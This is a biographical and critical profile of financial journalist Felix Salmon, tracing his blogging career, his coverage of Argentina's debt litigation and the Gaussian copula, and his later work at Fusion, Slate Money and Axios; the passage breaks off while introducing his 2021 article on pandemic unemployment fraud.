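# Felix Salmon: a professional biography of the financial journalist

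## From London to the Reuters blog, 1997–2014

Felix Salmon is a British-American financial journalist who made his name as a blogger around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. He is now a senior writer at Bloomberg News and hosts Slate Money, a weekly podcast about business and finance. He also wrote *The Phoenix Economy* (2023), a book on economic life after the Covid-19 pandemic.

According to the CV Salmon posted on his personal website, he studied at the University of Glasgow from 1991 to 1995, earning a first-class MA in History of Art and Philosophy and a prize in philosophy. *Felix Salmon*, a profile for event organizers, also lists both subjects, while some accounts mention only art history. Salmon himself used the shorter description in an interview excerpted by Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, where he recalled being an "unemployable art history graduate"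 in a weak British job market. Only Euromoney, a London publisher covering international capital markets, would hire him, and he did not yet know what a bond was.

Salmon stayed at Euromoney in London from June 1995 to December 1996, then went to New York to write about US and Latin American markets for InterMoney, a financial website. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) dates his arrival in the United States to 1997, but his CV lists the New York job as starting in December 1996, so he presumably moved around the new year. From December 1998 he was Latin America editor at the wire service Bridge News, where he wrote daily market commentary and, in 1999, began blogging. In December 2000 he rejoined Euromoney as Latin America editor, now in New York. Argentina defaulted on its debts a year later, and Salmon was still writing about the consequences in 2014.

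Salmon next joined Roubini Global Economics, the economist Nouriel Roubini's firm, where he created the blog Economonitor. Brad Setser, an economist with his own finance blog, welcomed him in a post on the Council on Foreign Relations website. Setser wrote that Salmon wanted frequent updates and short, sharp comments, which was not how Setser or Roubini wrote. He also disagreed with Salmon about China and OPEC. Salmon then moved to Condé Nast's business magazine *Portfolio* to write its Market Movers blog. By June 2007 he was examining the risks in collateralized debt obligations, securities that divide a pool of loans into slices. Reuters hired him to head a global financial blog from 1 April 2009, according to Talking Biz News' *Salmon leaving Portfolio for Reuters* (2009). Ryan Avent of *The Economist* took over Market Movers the same month, according to the site's *New blogs on Portfolio*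 (2009).

### What a finance blogger did

In 2008, a wire reporter reported what had happened and who had commented, left out opinion, and moved on to the next story. As a blogger, Salmon started from the published story. He read it alongside other coverage, argued with it the same day, linked to the documents and rival accounts so that readers could check him, and returned to the subject if somebody showed he was wrong.

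Blog commenters were often experts. When Setser closed his blog on the Council on Foreign Relations site, he listed among its commenters a bond market veteran, a currency trader in London, an emerging-markets specialist in Beijing and a former professional watcher of the Federal Reserve. Setser saw the chance to work through hard questions with such people in real time as the web's great advantage. This mattered in a crisis involving financial instruments that few general reporters understood.

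Talking Biz News' *The blogging world of Felix Salmon* (2009) quotes the journalist Marion Maneker's view that in hiring Salmon, Reuters, one of the original one-way communications systems, had recognized the value of open-ended conversation. Roubini praised Salmon, his former blogger, for admitting mistakes without getting defensive. The article also quotes Salmon telling Maneker, "I have no equity in being right". He would take the other side of an argument to see where it went. The drawback is that a writer who works this way will be wrong in public fairly often.

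He criticized both his employer and his peers. In July 2009 he argued on the Reuters blog that Reuters should not buy the commentary site Breakingviews because the company had already built its own commentary team. Talking Biz News' *Why Reuters shouldn't purchase Breakingviews.com* (2009) quotes the post at length. That November he attacked Henry Blodget, the chief executive of Business Insider. Blodget replied, in Talking Biz News' *Blodget responds to Salmon slam* (2009), that he had helped build a site with more than two million readers a month and 20 full-time jobs, ten of them for journalists.

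A year later *CJR* gave Salmon a fellowship to criticize economic coverage while he kept his Reuters job. A friend of the magazine objected that a Reuters employee would be judging Bloomberg, Dow Jones and rival bloggers, and CJR published the objection in *The Felix Thing* (2010). The objection was fair. Salmon's readiness to attack his own company's plans shows some independence, but it doesn't reduce the conflict of interest when he criticizes a competitor.

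Salmon also held that reading and linking were part of a journalist's work. In a September 2010 post that Talking Biz News excerpted, he pointed to the mass of good material that old and new media published every day. He called himself a curator or aggregator and considered "editor" too grand a word. In September 2011 Reuters turned the habit into a product by launching Counterparties, a link blog (one that mainly selects and comments briefly on articles published elsewhere), with Salmon and Ryan McCarthy as editors. According to Talking Biz News, the name came from the heading Salmon already used for his daily lists of links.

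The American Statistical Association gave Salmon its 2010 Excellence in Statistical Reporting Award for his body of work, which by then included a *Wired* cover story on the Gaussian copula, a formula for joint default risk. In 2012 his Reuters work won the blogging category of the Gerald Loeb Awards, the business journalism prizes run by the UCLA Anderson School of Management. He left Reuters for the media company Fusion in April 2014. The Baron's *Blogger leaves Reuters 'to do exciting things on the Internet'* (2014) reported that people had seen him as a key player in Reuters' plan for a consumer news operation.

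### Banks, stimulus and donations to Japan

Salmon came to believe that regulation could not contain the largest banks. An early version of this argument, excerpted in The Dish's *Why Simple Banks Can't Exist, And Must* (2010), drew on internet writer Clay Shirky's writing about institutions that grow too complex to simplify and so collapse. Salmon wrote that the biggest banks had to become much simpler but would not do so.

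JPMorgan's "London Whale" trading losses, the rigging of the Libor interest rate at Barclays and money laundering at HSBC gave Salmon new material in the summer of 2012. In July he published "Why finance can't be fixed with better regulation". He started from the British economist John Kay's argument that regulators depend on the industry for the detailed knowledge their rules require and so come to see the world as the industry does. Salmon added that in a healthy market a firm that cheats its clients loses them, but that this was not happening in finance. Kwak (2012) agreed in *Can Financial Regulation Be Fixed?*, giving the example of Goldman Sachs, whose clients knew its reputation but stayed, partly because they accepted bad treatment as a normal part of doing business and partly because the alternatives were no different. Salmon wanted the giants broken into many small pieces so that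 a bad reputation would start to hurt a firm.

Kay also proposed a remedy that would not require any breakups, a broad fiduciary duty, or legal obligation to act in the client's interest. Kwak illustrates it with ABACUS, a collateralized debt obligation that Goldman sold while the investor John Paulson was betting against it. Under the existing rules, the case depended on whether Goldman should have disclosed Paulson's position, but under Kay's proposal it would depend on whether Goldman had acted in its buyers' best interests. Wronged clients could also sue more easily.

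Salmon's account of the problem is more convincing than his proposal to break up the banks. The breakup would have to come from the same legislators and officials whom the industry has supposedly captured, and Salmon did not expect it soon. Smaller firms would give clients alternatives, but clients who accept sharp practice as an ordinary expense might not switch.

Salmon argued for more federal stimulus because investors frightened by the euro crisis were lending to the US government very cheaply, and he thought better infrastructure and more public jobs were worth far more than the interest. The usual objection is that the debt outlasts the low rates, because the government must later refinance it at market rates. This applies more to permanent payrolls than to one-off repairs, which the Treasury could have funded with long-term bonds at the rates of the time. Low rates also didn't answer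 critics who doubted that the government would choose its projects well or start them in time.

Salmon's post of March 2011, days after the earthquake and tsunami in Japan, seems to have angered readers more than anything else he wrote in these years. RealClearMarkets' *Don't Donate Money to Japan* (2011) reproduces it with the comments. Salmon argued against earmarked gifts, which a charity may spend on only one disaster. He had made the same case after the Haiti earthquake a year earlier. The Dish's *Donate, But Not To Haiti* (2010) reproduces his evidence that five years after the Asian tsunami, the Red Cross had spent only 83% of its $3.21 billion tsunami budget. More than half a billion dollars that could have gone to Haiti remained unspent. In Japan's case, he added that a rich country could raise whatever money it needed, so a lack of cash was not holding back the relief effort. He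 told readers to give generously but without restrictions, and said he had just sent $400 to Médecins Sans Frontières on those terms.

Many commenters read only the headline. One, writing from a school staffroom in northern Japan, found it extremely offensive. Others made better points. One noted that the British Red Cross appeal already let the charity use any surplus for other disasters, which removes much of the problem with earmarking. Salmon had accused GlobalGiving, a fundraising site, of not knowing what it would do with the money. In response, Kevin Conroy of GlobalGiving named the organizations that would receive it.

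The economist Tyler Cowen usually sympathized with such arguments but rejected this one in *Should you send aid to Japan?* (2011), published on Marginal Revolution. He wrote that aid to Japan was unusually likely to be used as intended and would signal American partnership with an important ally. His most damaging point was that a donor moved by the tsunami would probably not send the money to a poorer country instead, so the choice was between giving to Japan and giving nothing.

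Salmon's advice depended on what donors would otherwise do, but he had no evidence about that. His claims about Japan's needs were better supported. MSF was drawing on unrestricted funds, and GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities, pointed out that MSF was refusing gifts earmarked for Japan. An MSF representative told NPR that the organization had a very big role to play in Haiti but not necessarily in Japan (KUNC, 2011).

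### Argentina against Elliott

Salmon drew on what he had learned at Euromoney and Bridge when he wrote about the Argentine debt case. That writing is the best record of how he argued, because he bet money on the case.

In December 2001 Argentina defaulted on more than $95 billion of external debt, according to *We won't cry for Argentina* (about $92 billion in other accounts). In 2005 and 2010 it offered to swap the defaulted bonds for new ones worth less than 30 cents on the dollar, and holders of more than 91% of the debt accepted. The rest became known as "holdouts". Some were pensioners who had bought their bonds in the 1990s. Others were hedge funds that had bought the old bonds at a discount, as Bagchi recounts in *How Not to Read Bonds*. The most important was Elliott Associates, which sued through its affiliate NML Capital.

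Nobody disputed that Argentina owed Elliott the money, but Elliott had trouble collecting it because Argentina ignored court judgments and the law shielded its foreign reserves from seizure. Elliott turned to the *pari passu* (equal-treatment) clause, a piece of boilerplate in the old bonds. SCOTUSblog paraphrases it loosely as a promise that all investors have the same rights. The clause's first sentence ranked the bonds equally among themselves. The second ranked Argentina's *payment obligations* on them at least equally with its other unsecured foreign debt. Elliott relied on the second sentence, arguing that Argentina was breaking its promise if it paid the new bonds and not the old.

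Thomas Griesa, the federal judge in New York who had handled the Argentine cases for a decade, agreed. In February 2012 he ordered Argentina not to pay the new bonds without also making a "ratable payment" to NML. Because NML's whole claim was already due, Argentina would have to pay it in full if it paid what was due on a new bond, even a single interest coupon. Trésor-Economics, a French Treasury series, puts NML's claim at $1.33 billion. The order also covered anyone who helped to make the payments. Argentina's money reached the new bondholders through their trustee, Bank of New York, which was based in New York and could not ignore the order.

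Salmon thought the appeals court would throw this out, mainly because the US government had sided with Argentina. In *Argentina vs Elliott*, published in late April 2012, he allowed that the case could go either way and disclosed a $5 bet on Argentina against Reynolds Holding, who he conceded was much more of a lawyer than he was. A commenter signing as "anoldbanker" replied at length that Salmon was confusing breach with remedy. The commenter argued that Argentina had plainly broken its contract by passing a law that barred payment to the holdouts, and that the judge then had discretion over what to do about it. Anna Gelpern, a law professor who covered the case on the blog Credit Slips, linked to Salmon's coverage in *Pari Passu* (2012) and called Elliott's attempt to separate "equal treatment" from "pari passu" kind of silly.

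After the July hearing, Salmon grew more confident that Argentina would win. In *Why Argentina's likely to beat Elliott Associates* (2012), he argued that US law on sovereign immunity prevented a court from telling a foreign state what to do with its own reserves. He also argued that the order would put Bank of New York in a dilemma, because it had to pass the money on to the bondholders, who owned it, but might be in contempt of court if it did. Ruling for Argentina would be the easiest way to avoid these problems, and Salmon guessed that the judges had been harsh with its lawyer because they meant to let his client win. One reader replied that Salmon was overstating the bank's dilemma, since courts have a standard procedure for a custodian facing rival claims to the same asset.

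On 26 October the appeals court ruled unanimously for Elliott. Salmon opened that day's post, *Argentina's Stunning Pari Passu Loss* (2012), by saying that he had been wrong and had paid Holding his $5. He then explained the order, quoting the court at length, and said why he still found its reasoning on immunity weak. The judges had said that the order did not force Argentina to pay anyone. Salmon agreed, but replied that if Argentina wanted to stay current on its new bonds, it now had to pay the holdouts as well. The annual cost of insuring Argentine debt against default rose by 3.5 percentage points that day, to 13.25% of the sum insured. Gelpern, writing in Credit Slips' *Argentina Lost! Elliott Won! Pari Passu Rules!* (2012), had not expected the result either.

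Salmon's revised forecasts were mixed. He now expected Elliott to win, and in August 2013 the same court ruled for it again, a decision he covered in *Elliott vs Argentina* (2013). He had also supposed that the Supreme Court would at least hear a case in which the government backed the losing side, but in June 2014 it declined to. In *Hedge Fund vs. Sovereign* (2014), Salmon placed the US federal courts among the "dangerous fundamentalists" able to bring a country to its knees. That summer Argentina defaulted on its new bondholders because it could not pay them without paying Elliott, as Salmon had warned in 2012 might happen. The commenter "anoldbanker" had been right about the appeal but wrong to be sure that Argentina's lawyers would find a way to pay through other jurisdictions.

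By then Salmon had left Reuters and was trying other forms. He made a video explaining the dispute with Lego, and in August 2014 John Oliver's satirical news program *Last Week Tonight* used it.

The larger disagreement was over how the ruling would affect other countries. Salmon believed it would make every future debt restructuring harder by encouraging holdouts. A reader had told him in April 2012, in a comment reposted as *eine Antwort auf Felix Salmon* (2012), that Argentina was unique because no other country combined so strong a clause, a clear breach of it, and bonds without collective action clauses, which let a majority of holders bind the rest. In 2016 a new Argentine government settled with NML. That December, about five years after the precedent Salmon feared was set, Griesa ruled that paying some creditors and not others does not by itself breach the clause. *Pari Passu Undone*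 (Blakemore and Lockman 2017), written for the law firm that had defended Argentina, treats the decision as the end of the ratable-payment reading. Salmon had lost his $5 bet with Holding because of Griesa's earlier ruling, but the judge ended up much nearer to Salmon's view of the clause.

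## The Wired articles on financial models and trading algorithms

Salmon was still writing Market Movers for *Portfolio* in February 2009, when *Wired* put his story about a credit-risk formula on its cover. He had been arguing about the securities behind it for almost two years. On 28 June 2007, when Bear Stearns hedge funds were in trouble over subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit), he set out what might go wrong in *Unpacking the Risks in the CDO Market*.

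### The 2007 posts

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) divides a pool of debt into slices that take losses in a fixed order. *The Devil Is in the Tails* (2010), by the mathematicians Catherine Donnelly and Paul Embrechts, gives typical proportions. The "equity" slice takes losses up to 5% of the pool's value, the "mezzanine" slice takes the next 15%, and the senior slice takes the rest. On a $100 million pool, senior investors lose nothing until losses pass $20 million. Because of that cushion, a pool of bonds rated BBB, near the bottom of investment grade, could produce a large slice rated AAA.

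Salmon described four risks that could make one another worse. Subprime borrowers might default, and their defaults might pass through to the riskier CDO slices. Investors might then sell, and because CDOs were hard to sell quickly, prices could fall well below what the credit risk justified. AAA slices were already reportedly getting bids at yields 2.7 percentage points or more above Treasuries, though Salmon thought them very unlikely to default. Finally, a supply of cheap secondhand CDOs would end demand for new ones, and lending would dry up. Subprime borrowers would then find it harder to refinance, and more of them would default.

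Salmon said the links between the risks were far from clear and that they might or might not set each other off, so there was cause for concern but not for panic. He did not say that nobody could predict such a cascade. In a follow-up, *When Papers Promise But Don't Deliver, CDO Edition*, he searched a paper by Joseph Mason and Josh Rosner for a demonstrated link between falling house prices and losses on investment-grade CDOs, but couldn't find one.

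Another post, *Blogging Risks in the CDO Market*, came closer to explaining what went wrong. Brad Setser had asked Salmon how a CDO made up entirely of mezzanine subprime slices could be mostly investment grade. Salmon guessed that bankers had persuaded the rating agencies that mortgages from all over the country wouldn't go bad at once, and that the agencies, which earned large fees from CDOs, hadn't asked many questions. He then backed away from this guess, although it was better than his second thoughts. The agencies were "not normally that stupid", he wrote, and readers should approach CDO horror stories with "extreme skepticism".

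### Li's formula

The *Wired* article, "Recipe for Disaster: The Formula That Killed Wall Street", was about correlation, the tendency of borrowers to default together. Losses on a big pool stay close to their average and almost never reach the senior slice when defaults are independent, but they can reach it when borrowers default together. According to the excerpts in CJR's *Wired and the Math Formula of Doom* (2009), Salmon wrote that before investors had a model of correlation, they were comfortable with mortgage pools only if Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, and so implicitly the federal government, stood behind them.

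David X. Li, a statistician who had worked as a modeler at two Canadian banks, published his method for modeling joint defaults in 2000. Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears (2014), in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, trace it to life insurance. Insurers pricing a joint annuity for a married couple usually assumed that the spouses' deaths were independent, although losing a spouse can raise a person's risk of dying. Three researchers had modeled this "broken heart" effect with a copula, a function that joins separate probabilities into a joint one, and found that accounting for the effect lowered the annuity's value by about 5%. Li had taught alongside one of them. He treated a company's default like a death, and his main example was the Gaussian copula, which takes its correlations from the normal distribution.

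For two loans, A and B, the formula is:

Pr(A and B both default) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(p_A), Φ⁻¹(p_B); ρ)

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities that loan A and loan B, respectively, default within some period. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and Φ⁻¹ gives the point below which a standard normal variable falls with a given probability. For a 5% chance, that point is about −1.645. Φ₂ is the probability that two such variables both fall below their points when the correlation between them is ρ. It is as if each borrower drew a hidden score and defaulted if it was too low, with ρ measuring how closely the scores move together. Li's version used the probability of default by any given date, so it covered when borrowers defaulted as well as whether they did.

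Suppose two loans each have a 5% chance of default. If ρ is 0, the probability that both default is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. If ρ is 1, the loans always default together, so the probability is 5%.

The effect on a senior slice is larger. Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, had earlier solved the case of a very large pool of equal loans. If each loan defaults with probability p, the share L of the pool that defaults follows:

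Pr(L ≤ x) = Φ((√(1−ρ) Φ⁻¹(x) − Φ⁻¹(p)) / √ρ)

The last column below applies this to 5% loans and a senior slice that loses money once losses pass 20%, assuming lenders recover nothing from a defaulted loan.

| Correlation ρ | Two loans: both default | Very large pool: losses reach the senior slice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37% | 0.37% |
| 0.3 | 0.71% | 4.3% |
| 0.6 | 1.55% | 7.5% |
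| 1 | 5% | 5% |

The average loss on the pool is 5% in every row. Correlation changes only who bears it. An analyst who puts in 0.1 when the true figure is 0.3 will understate the chance of a senior loss more than elevenfold, and will see nothing odd in the pool's average. (At a correlation of 1 the chance falls back to 5%, but the whole pool is then lost.)

Even the direction of the error is hard to guess for the middle slices. Donnelly and Embrechts model a CDO of 125 bonds in which the mezzanine slice absorbs the fourth to sixth defaults. Higher correlation raises the expected loss on that slice when each bond has a 1% chance of default, but lowers it when the chance is 4%. Bankers then built new CDOs out of mezzanine slices. A buyer of a CDO made of 150 slices, each backed by 150 bonds, had to model 22,500 bonds and read about 22,500 pages of contracts, at roughly 150 pages per contract.

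The model's results depended on how ρ was estimated. In Salmon's account, Li took a shortcut by inferring it from the prices of credit default swaps, which insure a lender against default, instead of from the scarce record of actual defaults. The swaps had existed for less than a decade, and house prices had soared throughout. A boom hides risk because a homeowner who loses a job can sell or refinance, so the few defaults come mostly from personal misfortune and look independent. When prices fall nationally, homeowners across the country lose those options at once. Salmon wrote that bankers knew their models were sensitive to house prices, but that nobody was willing to stop making CDOs.

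Salmon didn't blame Li, who had warned that people were misusing the formula. In Marketplace's *Did math formula cause financial crisis?* (2009), he said Wall Street was at fault. He said that if only a few firms had relied on the formula, they would have lost money but the system would have survived.

### What the critics found

Salmon's account suggests that bankers trusted the formula because it gave them one simple number. *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (2014), a companion article by MacKenzie and Spears, examines how bankers used it. The two articles draw on 114 interviews, 29 with "quants", the industry's name for its modelers. Eight of the quants were interviewed before the crisis, so hindsight can't explain their answers. Five of the eight gave a view of the formula, and four disliked it, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth, the most junior,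 came closest to defending it but conceded that it tended to underestimate extreme events.

They went on using it largely because of how banks paid their traders. A trader who sold a ten-year deal wanted the bank to count the expected profit in time for that year's bonus. After Enron's collapse, auditors became wary of this and wanted a valuation they could check, which in practice meant the model everyone else used. A quant with a better model would have had trouble getting it past the auditors and risk controllers, and might have lost money for years while the rest of the market priced by the old one. J.P. Morgan's quants devised the version that became standard, yet the bank adopted it for its own valuations only a year later, because its competitors had. This supports Salmon's point that everybody used the same formula, though the reason had little to do with faith in it.

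The bank desks that used the formula this way dealt mainly in CDOs of corporate debt and lost amounts that a global bank could survive. The ruinous losses came from CDOs built out of mortgage securities: $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS. Many of the firms that made these CDOs did little correlation analysis of their own. They could download Standard & Poor's rating software and check that a planned CDO would get a large enough AAA slice. A senior figure at one firm managing such CDOs gave MacKenzie a blank stare when he asked which correlation model the firm had used.

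The software used a Gaussian copula, but a simpler kind that predated Li's work and modeled a single period. Standard & Poor's adopted Li's kind only in December 2005, and Fitch never did. For this reason MacKenzie and Spears call Salmon "quite wrong" to focus on Li. In 2001 Standard & Poor's set the correlation between two securities backed by subprime mortgages at 0.3, the figure it used for two companies in the same industry. It had very little data on mortgage securities, so the number was largely a judgment. Bankers exploited this by buying the highest-yielding, and so probably the riskiest, mortgage securities that would still pass and turning them into AAA slices. Their demand pushed aside the traditional buyers, who had examined the underlying mortgages carefully.

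This undercuts the part of Salmon's article about market prices. In Li's model, swap prices could supply each company's chance of default, but correlation was a separate input, which banks in the late 1990s usually estimated from share prices. They began to infer it from CDO prices only after 2003, when standardized corporate CDOs started trading. Even then the method was unreliable. *Credit models and the crisis* (2009), a technical paper, notes that some market prices fit more than one correlation and others fit none. But the rating agencies didn't use market prices for mortgage CDOs. Goldman Sachs did, and MacKenzie and Spears suspect that this may have helped it get out of subprime from late 2006, although they couldn't interview the people involved. The boom misled the agencies because their default estimates came from historical records that covered almost continuously rising house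 prices and one mild recession.

When an early version of this research came out in 2012, Salmon wrote a reply. Cathy O'Neil, who blogs as mathbabe, called his reply entertaining in *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game* (2012), but also praised the researchers for paying attention to the pressures on quants inside banks.

Donnelly and Embrechts were defending mathematics, and their main criticism of the formula was that a bank could estimate the correlation, ρ, perfectly and still be badly wrong about disasters. Under a Gaussian copula with any correlation below 1, the chance that one variable is extreme, given that the other is, shrinks toward zero as the threshold for "extreme" rises. The model therefore treats defaults as nearly independent in a bad enough crisis, when real companies fail in clusters. To show that this matters in practice, they drew 5,000 random pairs from a Gaussian copula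 and 5,000 from an alternative, the Gumbel copula, with the overall correlation about 0.7 in both cases. Both values exceeded 2 in 43 of the Gaussian pairs and 70 of the Gumbel pairs, and both exceeded 3 in one Gaussian pair and five Gumbel pairs.

Donnelly and Embrechts also reject the idea that few people knew of this weakness. Embrechts had pointed it out in a talk at Columbia University in March 1999, where Li approached him during the coffee break to discuss using copulas for credit. In May 2005, after downgrades of Ford and General Motors, hedges built on the model made losses worse, and the *Wall Street Journal* ran a front-page story about its limits. Donnelly and Embrechts acknowledge that Salmon had said the flaws were well known. The question of why nobody had noticed came from a later *Financial Times* article. The experts' knowledge does little to excuse the industry. *WARNING*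 (2010), a paper on the dangers of imitating physics in finance, concludes that managers ignored the quants who warned them because the CDO business was so profitable.

Much of Salmon's article holds up. Correlation was the number that mattered most for senior slices, the industry set it too low for mortgages, and the good years supplied misleading data. He was also right that people knew of the flaws and carried on. But he focused on the wrong man and misdescribed how the formula led to the losses. MacKenzie and Spears attribute the headline to *Wired*'s editors, but Salmon himself wrote that the formula would go down in history as instrumental in the losses. The word "killed" in the headline overstates the formula's role. A Gaussian copula was part of the rating process, but it did damage because the agencies fed it weak assumptions, bankers exploited those assumptions, and many investors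 could buy only what the agencies approved.

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) still repeats the headline and tells students that the mathematicians pricing CDOs didn't understand the assets or the model well enough to use it safely. But the pre-crisis interviews suggest that many of them understood the model's flaws quite well.

### Trading algorithms

Salmon, by then at Reuters, published his second *Wired* article, "Algorithms Take Control of Wall Street", with a co-author in December 2010. It covered the software that now decided what to buy and sell, and when, often without a person approving each trade. The article cited estimates that high-frequency trading, in which computers trade at great speed on tiny price movements, made up about 70% of stock market volume. It also cited Lexicon, a Dow Jones service that sent real-time financial news to professional investors, many of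 them computer programs.

When MIT Technology Review visited Tradeworx around the same time, the firm of about a dozen people had bought and sold 15 million shares before noon. Its programs looked for fleeting price movements and usually made money whether the market rose or fell. The 70% figure is less dramatic than it sounds because a firm like this adds to volume each time it buys and resells the same shares, while a pension fund that holds its shares for years adds very little. The estimate is good evidence of who was trading, but it doesn't show that algorithms determined what companies were worth.

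Salmon worried most about how the programs affected one another. On Fresh Air's *How High-Frequency Trading Is Changing Wall Street* (2011), he said they were ingrained in the financial system and increasingly hard to regulate. The same day he published extra material on his blog, including comments from Michael Kearns, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. According to Themis Trading's *Feedback loops* (2011), Kearns said Wall Street increasingly saw trading within the day as game theory, in which the best move for one program depends on what the others do. Testing each program separately can't show how the market will behave when they all react to one another.

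The obvious example was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US stocks and derivatives collapsed and rebounded extremely fast. The Conversation's later article *Flash crash jitters* calls it by far the biggest incident of its kind and predicts that such disruptions will grow more intense as computers get faster. It also finds that automation had given small investors the lower trading costs and the larger pool of buyers and sellers that its supporters promised. Salmon's concern about sudden breakdowns was reasonable, but unlike the mortgage CDOs, the flash crash mainly hurt people who sold at the bottom, before prices recovered.

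## Fusion, Axios, The Phoenix Economy and Bloomberg, 2014–2026

Salmon lost much of his reason for staying at Reuters in 2013, when its new chief executive, Andrew Rashbass, cancelled Reuters Next, a consumer news project that was over budget and had missed its deadlines. He told the *New York Times* that Reuters still did impeccable journalism, but that his opportunity to do "fun Internet stuff" had died with the project, according to The Baron's *Fun Internet stuff died with Reuters Next* (2014). He started as a senior editor at Fusion on 28 April 2014, according to Media Moves. Univision, the Spanish-language broadcaster, and Disney's ABC had launched Fusion the year before as a cable channel for millennials, and were now spending heavily on its website.

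### Fusion and "post-text"

Salmon explained the move in a Medium essay, which Poynter (2014) quotes, saying that the core of his work at Fusion would be "post-text". He argued that writing had done well online partly because it was easy and cheap to produce, and that Fusion had the money for animation, video and experiments with new forms. He told the *Times* that people in future would not get their information from "1,500-word blocks of text". According to TheWrap's *Reuters Finance Blogger Felix Salmon Departs for Fusion*, he would not have to lure readers to Fusion's own site, so he could publish wherever the audience already was.

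A HuffPost writer who admired Salmon's blog found all this baffling, noting that 1,500 words isn't much and complaining of "empty industry PR jargon". The writer also took Salmon to mean that text would soon be obsolete. That goes too far, since Salmon had said in the essay that he would of course still write. A better objection is that text is likely to last because it is cheap and quick to produce. Salmon had responded to the Argentine appeal ruling the day it came out, which would be hard to do with an animation.

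In practice he kept writing. On his personal site in June 2014, Salmon (2014) listed his recent pieces, including one on Timothy Geithner's memoir, one on voter ID reporting in the *New York Times* and a LinkedIn post arguing that salaries shouldn't be secret. He wasn't sure he would have a regular blog at Fusion. The Lego video on Argentina came closer to what he had promised.

One of his best-known Fusion pieces was the essay "To all the young journalists asking for advice...", published on 9 February 2015. He called journalism "a dumb career move" (quoted in Ragan's *‘#AdviceForYoungJournalists’ trend delivers lessons for PR pros, too*). He argued that too many people would do the work for nothing, and that those who got jobs like his owed them largely to luck and privilege. He thought it was a golden era for journalism but not for journalists. Ezra Klein of Vox wrote a more encouraging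 reply, according to Storybench's *Some of the best #AdviceForYoungJournalists* (2015), and a Twitter hashtag of rival advice trended worldwide for most of a day.

Quartz's *The dangers of telling young journalists to give up* accepts Salmon's account of the pay and privilege in journalism but rejects his advice. It argues that women, minorities and people without money are the most likely to follow the advice, which would make the profession more like the one he described. Salmon had also told those who cared only about great journalism that somebody would always publish them, perhaps for little or no money. Quartz's writer answered that only the well-off can afford to work that way. Both objections seem right, but they don't address his claim about supply and demand.

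Fusion was in trouble by then. Ingram (2015), in *Fusion has hired stars and spent millions, but is anyone reading it?*, described a leaked traffic screenshot that showed fewer than 700 people reading the site and 32 on its top story. Alexis Madrigal, Fusion's editor-in-chief, responded with a screenshot showing more than five million users in the previous month. Both figures could be true, since five million people who each visited once a month for five minutes would put an average of about 580 on the site at a time. Fusion drew many visitors but didn't keep them long, which was a poor return for a company with 250 employees and another $30 million from its backers.

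Univision bought Disney's half of Fusion in April 2016, as Bilton (2016) reported, and made deep cuts that November. Salmon left in January 2018. Within days The Awl, a website that was closing for lack of money, reported that Fusion had been paying him $400,000 a year. CJR's *Layoffs, shutdowns, and salary outrage* (2018) noted the frustration among journalists, "and perhaps more than a little envy", in a week of job losses. Salmon had argued for openness about pay in 2014.

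The harshest account came that May in Jezebel's *Univision Is A Fucking Mess*, which puts his salary at more than $400,000 and says he earned it by doing, "as far as anyone could tell, nothing in particular". Its writers worked for a sister company of Fusion's and were expecting layoffs of their own, though they had interviewed more than two dozen current and former Univision employees. The line is unfair if taken literally, because he plainly published, but it is harder to dispute as a complaint that he delivered little of the new medium he had announced. His pay did not cause Fusion's failure. A year of it came to about 1% of the $35 million the company reportedly lost in 2014, and the same article describes staff whose assignments changed every few months and executives who spent seven-figure sums buying traffic.

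### Slate Money

On 10 May 2014, Salmon started *Slate Money*, a weekly podcast separate from his work at Fusion. It has outlasted his jobs at Fusion and Axios. The first episode covered the upcoming flotation of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, a fight between Sotheby's and the investor Dan Loeb, and Seattle's plan for a $15 minimum wage. Two weeks later the hosts discussed reparations for the descendants of slaves and whether Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, should take six-figure speaking fees.

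His first co-hosts were Jordan Weissmann, Slate's financial columnist, and Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who had blogged about his quarrel with the historians of the Gaussian copula. O'Neil left in 2017, and Anna Szymanski, who had analyzed risk in emerging markets, replaced her. By 2023 his co-hosts were Emily Peck, a colleague at Axios, and Elizabeth Spiers, the founding editor of Gawker. The format suits someone who likes to try out arguments, because a co-host can correct him while he is speaking, whereas commenters on his Reuters blog corrected him after he published.

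The podcast also continued through the months between Fusion and Axios, when he freelanced. He wrote a *Wired* column about Wealthfront, an automated investment adviser that he thought was heading in a very worrying direction. He also returned to the subject of his degree in *Blockbuster Shows Are Ruining Art Museums* and other pieces. For one of them, he went through 15 years of solo exhibitions at MOCA in Los Angeles to see what had changed under Helen Molesworth, the curator the museum had just fired.

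### Axios and its newsletters

Axios, a news company built around short email newsletters, hired Salmon as chief financial correspondent in August 2018. In a *Vanity Fair* report that Climateer Investing (2018) reposted, Joe Pompeo called him an "inveterate provocateur" and presented the hire as part of an effort to attract Bloomberg's readers. Axios then had about 50 journalists and had recently raised another $20 million, partly to hire more.

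Axios breaks its stories into bullet points under stock labels such as "Why it matters", "By the numbers" and "The bottom line". Its newsletters open with a word count and a reading time. Salmon had predicted in 2014 that readers would give up 1,500-word blocks of text, and Axios replaced such blocks with shorter pieces of text. Readers can find the main point in seconds, but the format leaves little room for long quotations from documents, qualifications and the steps between a fact and a conclusion, all of which Salmon's blog posts had depended on.

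His first newsletter was Axios Edge, a weekly on markets, business and economics. By 2021 he was writing Axios Capital, and by 2025 he wrote the weekend edition of Axios Markets. Axios Macro is Neil Irwin and Courtenay Brown's newsletter, though some accounts credit Salmon with launching it, perhaps because Axios hired him and Brown at the same time. His Axios author page lists only Axios Markets as his.

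### The $400 billion article

On 10 June 2021 Salmon published *Half of the pandemic's unemployment money may have been stolen*, the most criticized article of his Axios years. When the pandemic struck, US states had decided to pay jobless claims quickly and deal with fraud later. Criminals used stolen identities to claim benefits, had "mules" withdraw the cash, and often sent it abroad as bitcoin. Salmon wrote that the losses could easily reach $400 billion "according to some estimates".

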